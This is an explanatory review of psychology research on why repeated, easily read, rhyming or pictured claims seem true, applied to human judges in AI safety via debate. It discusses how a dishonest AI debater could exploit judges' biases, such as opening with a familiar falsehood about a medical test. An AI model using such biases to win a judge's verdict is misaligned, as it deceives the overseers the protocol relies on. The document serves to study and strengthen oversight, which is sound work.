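# Why easy and intuitive claims seem true, and what this predicts for human judges of AI debates

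## What a debate judge must decide, and the notions to keep apart

Besides weighing the evidence, people can find a claim more credible because it is easy to read, they have seen it before, it matches their first guess or it completes a good story. Psychologists have long studied these influences, mostly with trivia statements, reasoning puzzles and short invented cases. Their findings matter for AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems reliable and under human control. Some plans for supervising advanced AI, including AI debate, rely on a person to pick the true one of two rival answers without knowing enough to work it out alone.

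### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer or even check unaided. Two AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge, who knows less than the debaters, reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each towards whatever makes the judge choose it, so truth affects the reward only through the judge's decision.

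Neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. The hope is that training ends with both telling the truth as convincingly as they can. But in experiments, researchers usually assign the true answer to one side, the honest debater, and a false answer to the other, to see which side wins.

The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge has then seen only one line of argument from a large tree of possible ones. The result is still evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong, because a strong debater with a better line would have taken it.

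This narrowing can let judges settle questions they could not compute for themselves, as a mathematical example shows. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a very large limit, and Bob thinks her total is wrong. Alice must then also give a total for the lower half of the range, and subtracting it from her overall total gives her count for the upper half. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too. Bob names a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that one number is prime. Irving and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. With perfect debaters, a judge capable only of quick calculations can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long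 it takes.

The judge in that theorem is limited but never makes a mistake. Human judges do, so the proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. The claim concerns the judge as well as the debaters, because a refutation helps only if the judge recognizes that it succeeds. The evidence in 2018 was limited to one experiment with an image classifier as the judge and some informal games between people. Irving and colleagues also worry about belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs rather than by its logic. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the opponent may never change the judge's mind. In the accompanying post, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving concede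 that humans might simply be poor judges, either because they can't settle even the simplest disputed facts or because they believe what they want to believe.

Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent contributes. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects that answer without hearing from an opponent.

### A medical test as the running example

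Suppose a disease affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 9% of healthy people. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

The simple falsehood is that a positive result means a 90% chance of disease. The true figure is about 9%. It comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, which here divides the share of people who are ill and test positive by the share of people who test positive at all:

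$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.01\times 0.90}{0.01\times 0.90+0.99\times 0.09}=\frac{0.009}{0.0981}\approx 0.092$$

The calculation is easier to follow with counts of people. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. The other 990 are healthy, but about 89 of them also test positive. So only 9 of the roughly 98 people who test positive have the disease. The false claim treats the chance that an ill person tests positive as the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. For this test, the two chances would be equal only if about 47% of the people tested had the disease.

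Specialists make the mistake too. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) gave 160 gynaecologists these figures in a question about breast cancer screening at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent believed the chance was 80% to 90%, and 19% believed it was 1%. According to the BBC's *Do doctors understand test results?*, the doctors had four options; almost half chose nine in ten, and only 21% chose the correct answer of one in ten, less than the 25% expected from random guessing.

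In a debate about the test, the dishonest debater can open by saying that the test catches nine cases in ten, so a positive result is 90% certain. The honest debater must first distinguish how often the test catches sick people from how likely someone who tests positive is to be sick, and then account for the healthy people the opponent left out. The dispute then narrows to whether 9% of 990 is far more than nine. The judge can check this, but must still understand why it settles the matter. Irving and colleagues themselves warn that people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge.

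### Five properties that a claim can have

It is tempting to say that the 90% answer wins because it is "easier". That word covers at least five different things.

How easy a claim is to read is separate from how intuitive it is. Psychologists use the term processing fluency for the felt ease with which a person reads, understands or recalls something. "A positive result means a 90% chance of disease" and "a positive result means a 9% chance of disease" differ by only one digit, so in the same type they are about equally easy to read. An experimenter could make the true 9% sentence easier to read by printing it in black and the false 90% sentence in pale grey, but this would not change the reason 90% sounds right.

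The reason is intuitive plausibility, which is how likely a claim seems at first thought, before any checking. *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* notes that many people assume a positive test makes disease highly probable. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* covers a version of the problem with slightly different figures, where the correct answer is about 8%, and attributes the surprise to the extreme base rate, meaning how rare the disease is among the people tested.

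Familiarity comes from past exposure, and either answer can be familiar. A nurse who has heard the 9% figure at every training day may still find it odd, while a patient who meets the 90% figure for the first time may find it obvious. Repetition can also make a sentence easier to process, so familiarity and clear print may work partly through the same feeling of ease. But experiments that repeat statements don't test typefaces, and neither they nor typeface experiments test first guesses.

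A claim or its justification is simple in structure when it has few premises, causes or steps. The two rival sentences about the test are equally simple, but the false one is justified by copying one number from the question, while the true one requires combining three. This kind of simplicity does not by itself make an answer attractive. The answer "1%" also copies a single number, the prevalence, but only 19% of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists gave it, while almost half answered nine in ten.

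How complex the truth seems to the judge depends on how the honest debater presents it. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer on a similar problem about colon cancer, where the right answer was about 5%. Twenty-four experienced physicians given the facts as probabilities gave answers from 1% to 99%. Of another 24 given the same facts as counts of people, 16 found the right answer. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023) tested 577 medical students, of whom 68% solved a problem stated in counts and 36% solved one stated in probabilities. That comparison is less clean because the problems also differed in content (one was about a choir, the other about mushrooms). Counts convey the same facts but leave the reader less multiplication to do, so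 a "complex truth" is complex partly because of how someone has chosen to state it.

Coherence is how well the parts of an account fit together, whether or not they are true. For example, a story might follow a patient whose clinic has just replaced an unreliable scanner. The new machine flags her on its first morning, the doctor calls her at work, and the surgeon finds the tumour in time. The parts all fit, and they leave the listener with the impression that positive results mean disease. Yet the story is neither simple nor familiar, since it is long, has many parts, and is new to the listener. An equally coherent story could follow one of the 89 healthy people through two frightening weeks to an all-clear.

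These properties often occur together, which is why writers confuse them. A popular falsehood tends to be short, often repeated and in line with people's first guesses. An experiment is useful because it varies one property while holding the others constant, and its result then applies only to that property. For instance, the finding that repeated trivia statements seem truer doesn't show whether a judge prefers a one-step argument to a three-step one.

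### Discernment and response bias

A judge's beliefs can also change in two ways, through a change in discernment or in response bias. Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Response bias is a general lean towards answering "true" or "false", whatever the claim. To separate them, a researcher has the judge rate both true and false claims, then counts hits (true claims the judge calls true) and false alarms (false claims the judge calls true). The table gives invented figures for three judges who each rate 100 true and 100 false claims.

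| Judge | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90 | 50 | 40 | 70% |
| Wary | 50 | 10 | 40 | 70% |
| Undiscerning | 70 | 70 | 0 | 50% |

The trusting judge and the wary judge are equally discerning and differ only in their lean. The trusting judge and the undiscerning one call the same number of claims true, 140 out of 200, but the undiscerning judge cannot tell truth from falsehood at all. Suppose a treatment such as clearer print turns a wary judge into a trusting one, leaving discernment unchanged. A researcher who tested only false claims would report that clear print makes people gullible, while one who tested only true claims would report that it helps people accept the truth.

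A general lean towards judging claims true does more harm in consultancy than in debate. A consultancy judge hears one answer, so the lean leads to error whenever the consultant is wrong. A debate judge chooses between two answers, and a lean that raises belief in both by the same amount does not change the choice. Only an influence that favours one side can change the winner. The honest debater is at a disadvantage if an influence regularly favours false answers over true ones. An experiment showing that people become more likely to believe all claims, true or false, does not demonstrate such an influence.

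### The call for social scientists

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that machine-learning researchers could not settle on their own whether people are good enough at judging which debater is telling the truth. They suspected that debate would correct judges' biases and extend their reasoning if the judges were above some threshold of ability, but that below it debate would amplify those biases and a debater's best strategy would be to exploit them. They called this an intuition and did not claim to know which side of the threshold people are on.

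AI systems in 2019 could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as the judge and both debaters. They asked how skilled untrained judges are, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, whether training or teamwork improves it, and whether some styles of debate are easier to judge. They thought a useful test question needs a known true answer, a plausible false one, and a full proof too long to fit in the debate. The medical test question meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the honest debater can set out the whole calculation in one turn. It is useful for separating notions, but it would poorly represent the questions on which people would most need debate. Irving and Askell also wondered whether debates about statistics make it too easy to lie.

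Their own trials were informal. In one, on theoretical computer science, the layperson judging the debate believed the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected. In a later debate, about quantum computers, a judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. Trials with a handful of colleagues can't establish an error rate. The first one does show that a judge can err by misunderstanding the question, and the account gives no sign that this judge preferred the simpler answer.

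The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since taken up this agenda. Its research priorities page *Cognitive Science*, which credits Irving and Askell as the inspiration, lists open problems about systematic human error. One is whether more time to reflect helps or hurts the people who rate AI outputs. Non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, and a second problem is whether similar signals exist for AI models. A third is whether, in a debate where one copy of a strong model points out the flaws in another copy's argument, people can tell which copy is correct. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal also led from AISI, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback on AI outputs measures. They write that decades of research have documented distortions in how people evaluate options,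 but that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgments of open-ended text.

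## Why repeated statements seem truer

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977, and more than 80 studies have replicated it since, according to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (Lesche and Stump, 2026). The effect could give a popular falsehood an advantage before a debate begins, because the judge may have heard it many times and never heard the true answer.

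### The standard experiment

*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) describes the typical procedure, which has two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read or hear a list of statements, usually trivia such as "Starfish have no brains" (which is true). They often do a small task as they go, such as rating how interesting each statement is.

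The test phase follows immediately or after a delay of minutes, weeks or even months. Participants judge the truth of a second list, in which about half the statements come from the first list and half are new. They answer on a scale, such as from 1 for "definitely false" to 6 for "definitely true", or choose "true" or "false". The effect is the difference between the average judgments of old and new statements. Researchers usually pick statements that few participants will know to be true or false, so that knowledge doesn't outweigh the influence of repetition.

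### How large the effect is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants, published between 1977 and 2025. They estimate the effect at g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. The statistic g is the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), with a small correction for sample size:

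$$g\approx\frac{\text{mean rating of repeated statements}-\text{mean rating of new statements}}{\text{standard deviation of the ratings}}$$

Suppose the ratings on a six-point scale have a standard deviation of one point. If new statements average 3.5, repeated ones average about 3.9.

Lesche and Stump give a more direct measure, because their database holds the individual judgments from 59 studies. Repetition raised the average rating by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. When participants could only answer "true" or "false", repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by 1.87. In their model, this raises the typical share of "true" answers from about 51% to about 66%. An effect of that size can sway someone who is undecided, but it would rarely convince someone who is confident that the statement is false.

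The figure of 0.37 includes a correction for small-study effects. Results from small studies vary widely, and if journals mainly publish the striking ones, the published average is too high. Ye, Attali and colleagues found this pattern, so they related each result to its imprecision and estimated what a perfectly precise study would show. Their *Supplementary Information* gives the uncorrected figure as 0.57.

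The previous meta-analysis, by Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke in 2010, covered 51 studies. It found an effect size of about 0.39 when comparing ratings of the same statement at first and second exposure, and about 0.50 when comparing repeated statements with new ones. Ye and colleagues used only the second comparison. Their uncorrected estimate is no lower than the corresponding 2010 figure, so their smaller estimate is due to the correction and is not evidence that the effect has weakened in newer studies.

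The effect seems real, but its average size is less certain, and the size varies widely between studies. Henderson and colleagues abandoned a planned meta-analysis because too many papers lacked the numbers needed to compute an effect size. Ye and colleagues estimated the missing values, including the standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effects. When they substituted the most extreme values they had seen elsewhere, the average effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. They rated only 43 of the 182 studies as having a low risk of bias, mostly because researchers had not registered their plans in advance, though the other studies did not report reliably larger effects.

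### What makes it larger or smaller

Ye and colleagues looked for features of the studies that might explain those differences. Together, the features accounted for about 37% of the variation between studies. The table gives their estimates for groups of studies, and the last column shows whether a difference remained after adjusting for the other features.

| Feature | Estimated effect (g) | Reliable difference? |
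|---|---|---|
| Kind of item | Plain statements 0.41; news headlines 0.17; opinions and marketing claims 0.47 | Headlines lower than plain statements |
| Task at first exposure | Only reading or listening 0.47; unrelated task 0.42; judging truth 0.10 | Judging truth lower |
| Sign of truth or falsity at first exposure | Marked true 0.70; unmarked 0.43; marked false −0.18 | Marked false lower |
| Time allowed at first exposure | Over 5 seconds 0.48; up to 5 seconds 0.39; own pace 0.34 | Longer time higher, but not in every check |
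| Delay before the test | None 0.46; same day 0.33; up to a week 0.36; longer 0.25 | No steady trend |
| Actual truth of the statement | True 0.46; false 0.33; unverifiable 0.31 | No |
| Wording | Identical 0.36; same meaning in other words 0.63 | No |
| Warning at first exposure that some statements are false | With 0.34; without 0.44 | No |

Repetition raises belief in true and false statements by similar amounts, so on average it makes people more trusting of familiar statements without making them better at telling true from false. In a debate, this helps whichever answer the judge has encountered before, whether or not it is true.

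Signs that a statement was false had the largest influence. When people learned that a statement was false as they first encountered it, they later rated it as less true than a new one. The form of the sign seems to matter. In the supplementary analysis, the estimate was −0.90 when researchers gave corrective feedback after the exposure phase and −0.21 when they identified an unreliable source, for example by having one voice read all the false statements. With a plain "false" label, it was 0.27, which is not clearly different from the estimate with no label. These three estimates are based on only seven, sixteen and five effect sizes respectively, so the ranking is tentative.

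Lesche and Stump found that the effect of repetition varied more between people than between experiments or statements. On the 0-to-1 scale, the average effect was 0.08 and the standard deviation between people was 0.10. If individual effects follow a bell curve, as is assumed in the model, about one person in five shows no effect or a reversed one. Attempts to identify these people by personality or thinking style have given mixed results.

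### Three accounts of the mechanism

The most widely held explanation is processing fluency. Reading a statement once makes it easier to process the next time. The reader feels this ease without noticing that it comes from repetition, and takes it as a sign that the statement is true. If this is right, other ways of making a statement easier to read, such as increasing its visual contrast, should also make people rate it as truer. The evidence for this is less consistent than the evidence for repetition. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) describes the results for visual contrast as mixed.

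A better test is to change what ease means to people. If they treat ease as a sign of truth because experience has taught them to, different experience should teach them to treat it as a sign of falsehood. Ye and colleagues cite research in which participants who had formed an implicit association between ease and falseness judged repeated statements less true than new ones. This reversal is easier to explain if people learn how to interpret the feeling of ease than if repetition simply strengthens belief.

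Another account is that people recognize a repeated statement but their source memory, or memory of where they met it, fails. Someone recognizes "Starfish have no brains" but has forgotten that it came from the first list. They suppose they heard it elsewhere, perhaps in a documentary, and so think it has independent support. This fits a finding by Arkes and colleagues, reported by Lesche and Stump, that the effect is larger when people attribute repeated statements to a source outside the experiment.

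In the pooled studies, the effect did not grow with delay. The estimates were 0.46 for an immediate test and 0.25 after more than a week. This account might predict growth, because people forget the source over time, but they also forget the statements themselves, which could hide it. Lesche and Stump found that people differ more from one another when the test comes on the same day. They suggest that soon after exposure some people can trace the familiarity to the experiment and discount it, while a week later hardly anyone can. They present this idea as preliminary, and they did not control for other differences between same-day and later tests.

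The newest of the three is the referential theory, associated with Unkelbach and Rom. It holds that a statement activates a person's existing memories of the things it refers to. "Starfish have no brains", for example, brings up starfish, brains and the idea of lacking something. The first reading strengthens the links between these memories. At the second reading, the person finds them connected in a coherent network and judges the statement true because of that coherence. On this account, ease of processing is a by-product of the stronger links.

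This theory gives meaning a larger role. Udry and Barber, whose work Ye and colleagues summarize, argue that repetition raises rated truth only if the meaning stays the same. Someone who has read that starfish have no brains should not find "Starfish have large brains" any truer, even though it mentions the same things. One finding from the meta-analysis fits this argument: restating a claim in new words raised its rated truth at least as much as repeating it exactly. But fluency theorists can also explain that finding, because a familiar idea is easier to understand in any wording. Ye and colleagues warn against treating their results as a test between the theories, and all three processes could contribute.

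### When ease is a reasonable guide

Reber and Unkelbach have argued that ease of processing is a reasonable cue to truth when most of the statements people meet are true. An anonymous referee made a related point in the published *Peer Review File* of the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, arguing that ease goes along with good signs of truth, such as coherence, agreement with what one knows, and agreement among other people. But people can't tell where the ease came from, so they also respond to ease that comes from a clear typeface or recent repetition.

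Bayes' rule, which gave the answer to the medical test problem, also gives the condition under which the cue works. Let *t* be the share of statements that are true, *f*<sub>T</sub> the share of true statements that feel easy, and *f*<sub>F</sub> the share of false statements that feel easy. An easy statement is more likely true than false when

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{easy})=\frac{t\,f_T}{t\,f_T+(1-t)\,f_F}>\frac{1}{2}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad t\,f_T>(1-t)\,f_F$$

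If true and false statements feel easy equally often, a person who believes every easy statement will be right more often than wrong only when *t*, the share of statements that are true, exceeds one half. If 80% of statements are true, that person will be right 80% of the time, but believing the difficult statements would work just as well, because the success comes entirely from the high share of truths. Ease helps to separate truth from falsehood only if true statements feel easy more often than false ones. This may well be so in ordinary life, if people hear truths repeated more often than falsehoods.

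A debate between one true and one false answer removes the advantage that familiarity gets from most everyday statements being true. Half of the answers are true by design, so *t* is one half and the condition reduces to *f*<sub>T</sub> > *f*<sub>F</sub>. A judge who relies on familiarity will do well on questions where the true answer is better known and badly on popular misconceptions. For a patient who has often heard that the medical test is "90% accurate", the false answer to the medical test question is the more familiar one.

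### Whether knowing better protects people

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised belief even when participants knew better, a failure they call knowledge neglect. Researchers had long assumed that repetition affects only people who do not know the answer. To test this, the team included statements that participants were likely to know were true or false. They estimated participants' knowledge from earlier norms and from a check at the end of the experiment.

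To find out how this could happen, Fazio and colleagues compared two multinomial models. In these models, each answer is the end of a path through a tree, with a probability at every fork. Both models have three probabilities. *K* is the chance that a person draws on relevant knowledge and answers correctly, *F* is the chance that they rely on fluency and answer "true", and *G* is the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on.

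The models differ in which comes first. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory, and fluency matters only if the search fails:

$$P(\text{"true"}\mid\text{true})=K+(1-K)\,[F+(1-F)\,G]$$
$$P(\text{"true"}\mid\text{false})=(1-K)\,[F+(1-F)\,G]$$

In the fluency-first model, people who rely on fluency answer "true" without consulting what they know:

$$P(\text{"true"}\mid\text{true})=F+(1-F)\,[K+(1-K)\,G]$$
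$$P(\text{"true"}\mid\text{false})=F+(1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

As an invented example, let *K* be 0.6, *G* be 0.5, and *F* be 0 for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones.

| | New statements | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements called true | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| False statements called true | 20% | 24% | 36% |
| Difference | 60 points | 60 points | 48 points |

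If people check their knowledge before relying on fluency, repetition raises the ratings of true and false statements equally, so people can still tell them apart as well as before. If people rely on fluency first, repetition makes them worse at telling true from false, mainly because they rate falsehoods they could have recognized as truer. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better.

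Two recent papers reopen the question. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) raises two objections to the comparison. First, in the original knowledge-first model, different combinations of *F* and *G* give exactly the same predictions, so no data could determine their values. Second, Fazio and colleagues used a single value of *K* for true and false statements, although it should be easier to confirm a truth than to reject a falsehood. If a person remembers that nocturnal desert animals sleep during the day, the statement "they sleep during the day" matches that memory directly. To reject "they sleep during the night", the same person has to retrieve a fact that the sentence doesn't contain and then notice the conflict.

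When the two models treated knowledge of truths and knowledge of falsehoods separately, they performed about equally well on the existing data. So the paper adds two new experiments, with 324 participants, to tell them apart. The first used statements that people strongly know to be false, because the models' predictions differ most there, as the middle row of the table suggests. The results favoured the knowledge-first model.

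Schmidt and Heck reached a different conclusion. They ran three experiments with 170, 208 and 240 German speakers, using 96 trivia statements, half of them well known. They told some participants that most of the statements in the test were true and told others that most were false, which should change how people guess but not what they know. In the second and third experiments, they paid participants for correct answers.

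Repetition still had an effect when participants were paid. In the third experiment, among participants told that 75% of the statements were true, repetition raised the share of "true" answers from 29% to 44% for well-known falsehoods and from 81% to 87% for well-known truths. The gap between truths and falsehoods shrank by about eight points, as expected if fluency comes first. Some of the narrowing could instead have occurred because the share for well-known truths was already high and had little room to rise.

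The fluency-first model fitted the data in all three experiments, while the original knowledge-first model failed in the second and third. Schmidt and Heck also tested a revised knowledge-first model, which estimates knowledge separately for true and false statements. They could not reject it in any experiment by the standard they had set, and it outperformed the fluency-first model in some analyses of the first two. They call their support for the fluency-first model cautious. *F* also depended on what participants had heard about the share of true statements. It was 0.08 when they expected mostly falsehoods and 0.26 when they expected mostly truths. A pure measure of fluency should not change with these expectations, so *F* may partly reflect recognition, coherence or a decision about how far to trust a familiar claim.

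Differences in the statements tested may explain some of the disagreement. In earlier testing, people had answered Schmidt and Heck's well-known items correctly 89% of the time, so participants could have been unsure of any given item. Almost nobody would accept the falsehoods in the 2025 paper. People may rely on what they know when they are certain of it, but also be swayed by familiarity when they are not. Age could matter too, since Schmidt and Heck cite a study by Brashier and colleagues in which older adults resisted the effect of repetition when they knew a statement was false.

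### Implausible statements

It is similarly uncertain whether repetition makes absurd claims seem truer. Henderson and colleagues list implausible statements among those that repetition makes more believable, citing a 2019 study by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook. But Ye and colleagues say that repetition did not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements.

These reports conflict less than they seem to, because the same change in odds shifts the acceptance rate less when that rate is near 0% or 100%. The odds ratio of 1.87 from Lesche and Stump's database would raise acceptance of a claim from 50% to about 65%, but from 2% to only about 3.7%. A small experiment could easily miss the second change. So repetition might barely increase a judge's belief in a claim that seems ridiculous, but increase it considerably for one that seems about as likely as not. The dangerous falsehoods in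 a debate are at least that plausible to begin with.

### A lean towards "true" or a faster uptake of evidence

The multinomial models use only people's answers. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, also used response times, which can show at what stage repetition acts. They fitted a diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two limits, "true" or "false". Someone with a bias towards "true" starts closer to that limit. The drift rate is how fast the total moves towards a limit. Non-decision time covers everything else, such as reading the sentence and pressing the key.

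In their first experiment, 75 people judged the truth of new and repeated statements after ten minutes and after a week. Repetition had all three possible effects: it biased people towards answering "true", increased the drift rate and shortened non-decision time. All three effects weakened over the week.

The second experiment, with 81 people, separated reading from judging. Participants read a question, sometimes one they had seen before, and then judged a one-word answer to it. They read repeated questions faster. When Stump and colleagues modelled only the time spent on the answer, the bias towards "true" remained but the effect on drift rate disappeared. The effect returned when they included reading time, perhaps because people begin to gather evidence while still reading the question.

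The bias is therefore the more consistent finding, and the effect on uptake depends on when timing starts. Stump and colleagues describe the faster uptake as faster accumulation of information in favour of the statement. It pushes in the same direction as the bias, so it gives no reason to think that people judge familiar claims more fairly.

### From trivia lists to a debate

This research provides limited evidence about debate judges. In the meta-analysis, 309 of the 366 effects came from plain statements, mostly trivia, and participants seldom had any reason to care about the answers. Ye and colleagues count 49 sources from Europe, 47 from North America and five from elsewhere, so the effect may differ in other populations. They also excluded studies in which people encountered a statement several times before the test, but a judge may have encountered a popular misconception dozens of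 times.

The largest difference between these studies and a debate is that participants judge one statement at a time, with nobody arguing against it. The studies could therefore overstate the effect of repetition in a debate, since signs that a statement is false sharply reduce it. They could also understate the effect, because Lesche and Stump cite evidence that it appears reliably only when people judge easy and difficult statements side by side, and a debate puts a familiar answer beside an unfamiliar one. Some studies are closer to a debate, but Ye and colleagues excluded those that repeated a statement in contradictory form and those that signalled truth or falsity when participants made their judgment.

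## Readable type, concrete wording, rhymes and pictures

Repeating a statement makes it easier to process but also makes it familiar, so experiments on repetition can't show whether ease alone makes a claim seem true. To find out, researchers have made statements easier to read, hear or picture without showing them twice. A debater may be able to choose the wording, layout and pictures, but can't control what the judge has already heard.

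### Colour contrast

The best-known experiment is in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999). Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stand out less. Participants called the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones more often than that.

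The difference was small. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) reports it as *d* = 0.13, on much the same scale as *g*. An effect of that size would raise the share of "true" answers from 50% to roughly 55%. Ye and colleagues' estimate of the effect of repetition is nearly three times as large. Parks and Toth (2006) varied the typeface instead of the colour and found no reliable overall effect of legibility.

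*Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth* (Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, 2007) tested whether ease of reading matters most when it is unexpected. A crisp statement after several pale ones is surprisingly easy to read, and the reader may take this as a sign that it is true. The effect was larger, at 0.51. The largest effects that Silva and colleagues list, from 1.09 to 1.65, come from Unkelbach's *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007). But participants had first judged easy statements with feedback, and the colour contrast of each of those statements had matched whether it was true or false. Effects that large probably reflect what participants had just learned about the colours more than everyday trust in clear print.

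Aktepe and Heck (2025) did not find the surprise effect in the two online studies they report in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*. They preregistered one of the studies, recording their plans before collecting data. They varied how many pale or crisp statements came in a row, and in one condition participants first calibrated the colours on their screens. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so higher contrast did make reading easier, but neither high contrast nor an unexpected switch to it changed the truth ratings. After pooling their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

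*Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) did find that people rated high-contrast statements as truer than pale ones, by 0.10 points on a six-point scale in one experiment and 0.24 in another. The pale statements were extremely faint. They scored below 1.5 on a contrast scale where text in the same colour as its background scores 1 and black on white scores 21. No sensible designer would make the text of a debate that faint. If contrast has an effect, it is small even under these conditions.

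### Concrete wording

In 2010, Hansen and Wänke reported that people find concretely worded statements truer than abstract ones with the same content. To give an invented example, "An octopus pumps its blood with three hearts" is concrete, while "The octopus is notable for its possession of three hearts" is more abstract. Debaters could easily use this effect by rewording their claims.

The effect of concrete wording has not replicated well. Henderson's *Dispelling illusions of truth* (2021) includes a replication published with two colleagues in 2019. It was a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data, and Hansen advised on it. The team decided in advance on the smallest effect worth caring about, and neither of their two experiments found a larger one. Henderson sees considerable cause to doubt that the effect exists, and reason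 to be sceptical of other truth effects that depend on subtle changes to a statement.

That scepticism doesn't apply to every change of wording. A debater who replaces "substantial false positives" with "89 healthy people" makes the claim more concrete, but also gives the judge a number to check. In the experiments on concreteness, researchers tried to keep the information constant.

### Rhyme

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, collected 30 rhyming sayings that people did not recognize, such as "Woes unite foes". They replaced a word in each with a synonym to make two versions that didn't rhyme, as in "Woes unite enemies" and "Misfortunes unite foes". Sixty students each saw one version of every saying and rated how accurately it described human behaviour, from 1 to 9. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two sets of non-rhyming versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33.

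A gap of about one point is large compared with the effects of contrast. People also seem unaware of it. When McGlone and Tofighbakhsh asked whether rhyming sayings were more accurate than others, all 60 students said no.

This experiment only partly supports the view, common among later writers, that rhyme makes sayings seem truer by increasing fluency. The students also rated how easily they understood each saying, and the rhyming versions scored no higher. Rhyme might still make a sentence easier to process in a way that such ratings miss. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggested that people treat beauty as a sign of truth when they lack the knowledge or motivation to examine a message.

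In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the same two researchers found the advantage again, but it shrank when they cautioned people to distinguish a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. Filkuková and Klempe found in 2013 that people rated rhyming advertising slogans as more trustworthy than non-rhyming ones. PsyPost's *Expressions such as "all for one, one for all" are perceived as more accurate* describes a similar result for phrases that reverse their word order. These findings are consistent with each other, but they don't include a large preregistered test of the original experiment.

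The sayings used in these experiments limit what the results show about debate. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh point out that it is hard to say what would make a saying like "Woes unite foes" true or false. A reader who can't check a claim has little to judge it by except its sound. But a reader can check the claim that 9% of 990 people is about 89, and nobody has shown that rhyme would make a denial of it more convincing.

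### Photographs that carry no evidence

A photograph can make a claim more believable even when it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Newman and colleagues showed this in 2012 using celebrities' names. One group of participants quickly judged the claim that each celebrity was alive, and another group quickly judged the claim that each was dead. When a name was unfamiliar, a photo of the celebrity at work made people in both groups more likely to answer "true". The photo therefore biased people towards answering "true" rather than towards thinking the celebrity was alive.

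*Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) also replicated the effect several times with general knowledge claims. For example, a picture of a bowl of macadamia nuts led more people to believe that macadamias belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. As the paper's title indicates, the effect depends on the context in which people judge the claims. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reports that the effect can outlast the few seconds in which people first judge a claim.

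Pictures increase belief in some claims more than others. Newman, Azad and colleagues (2016) asked people to judge predictions that the price of a commodity such as manganese would rise or fall. In their first two experiments, a photo of the commodity increased belief in positive predictions but had very little effect on negative ones. A debater who predicts a good outcome might therefore gain more from a picture than an opponent who predicts a bad one.

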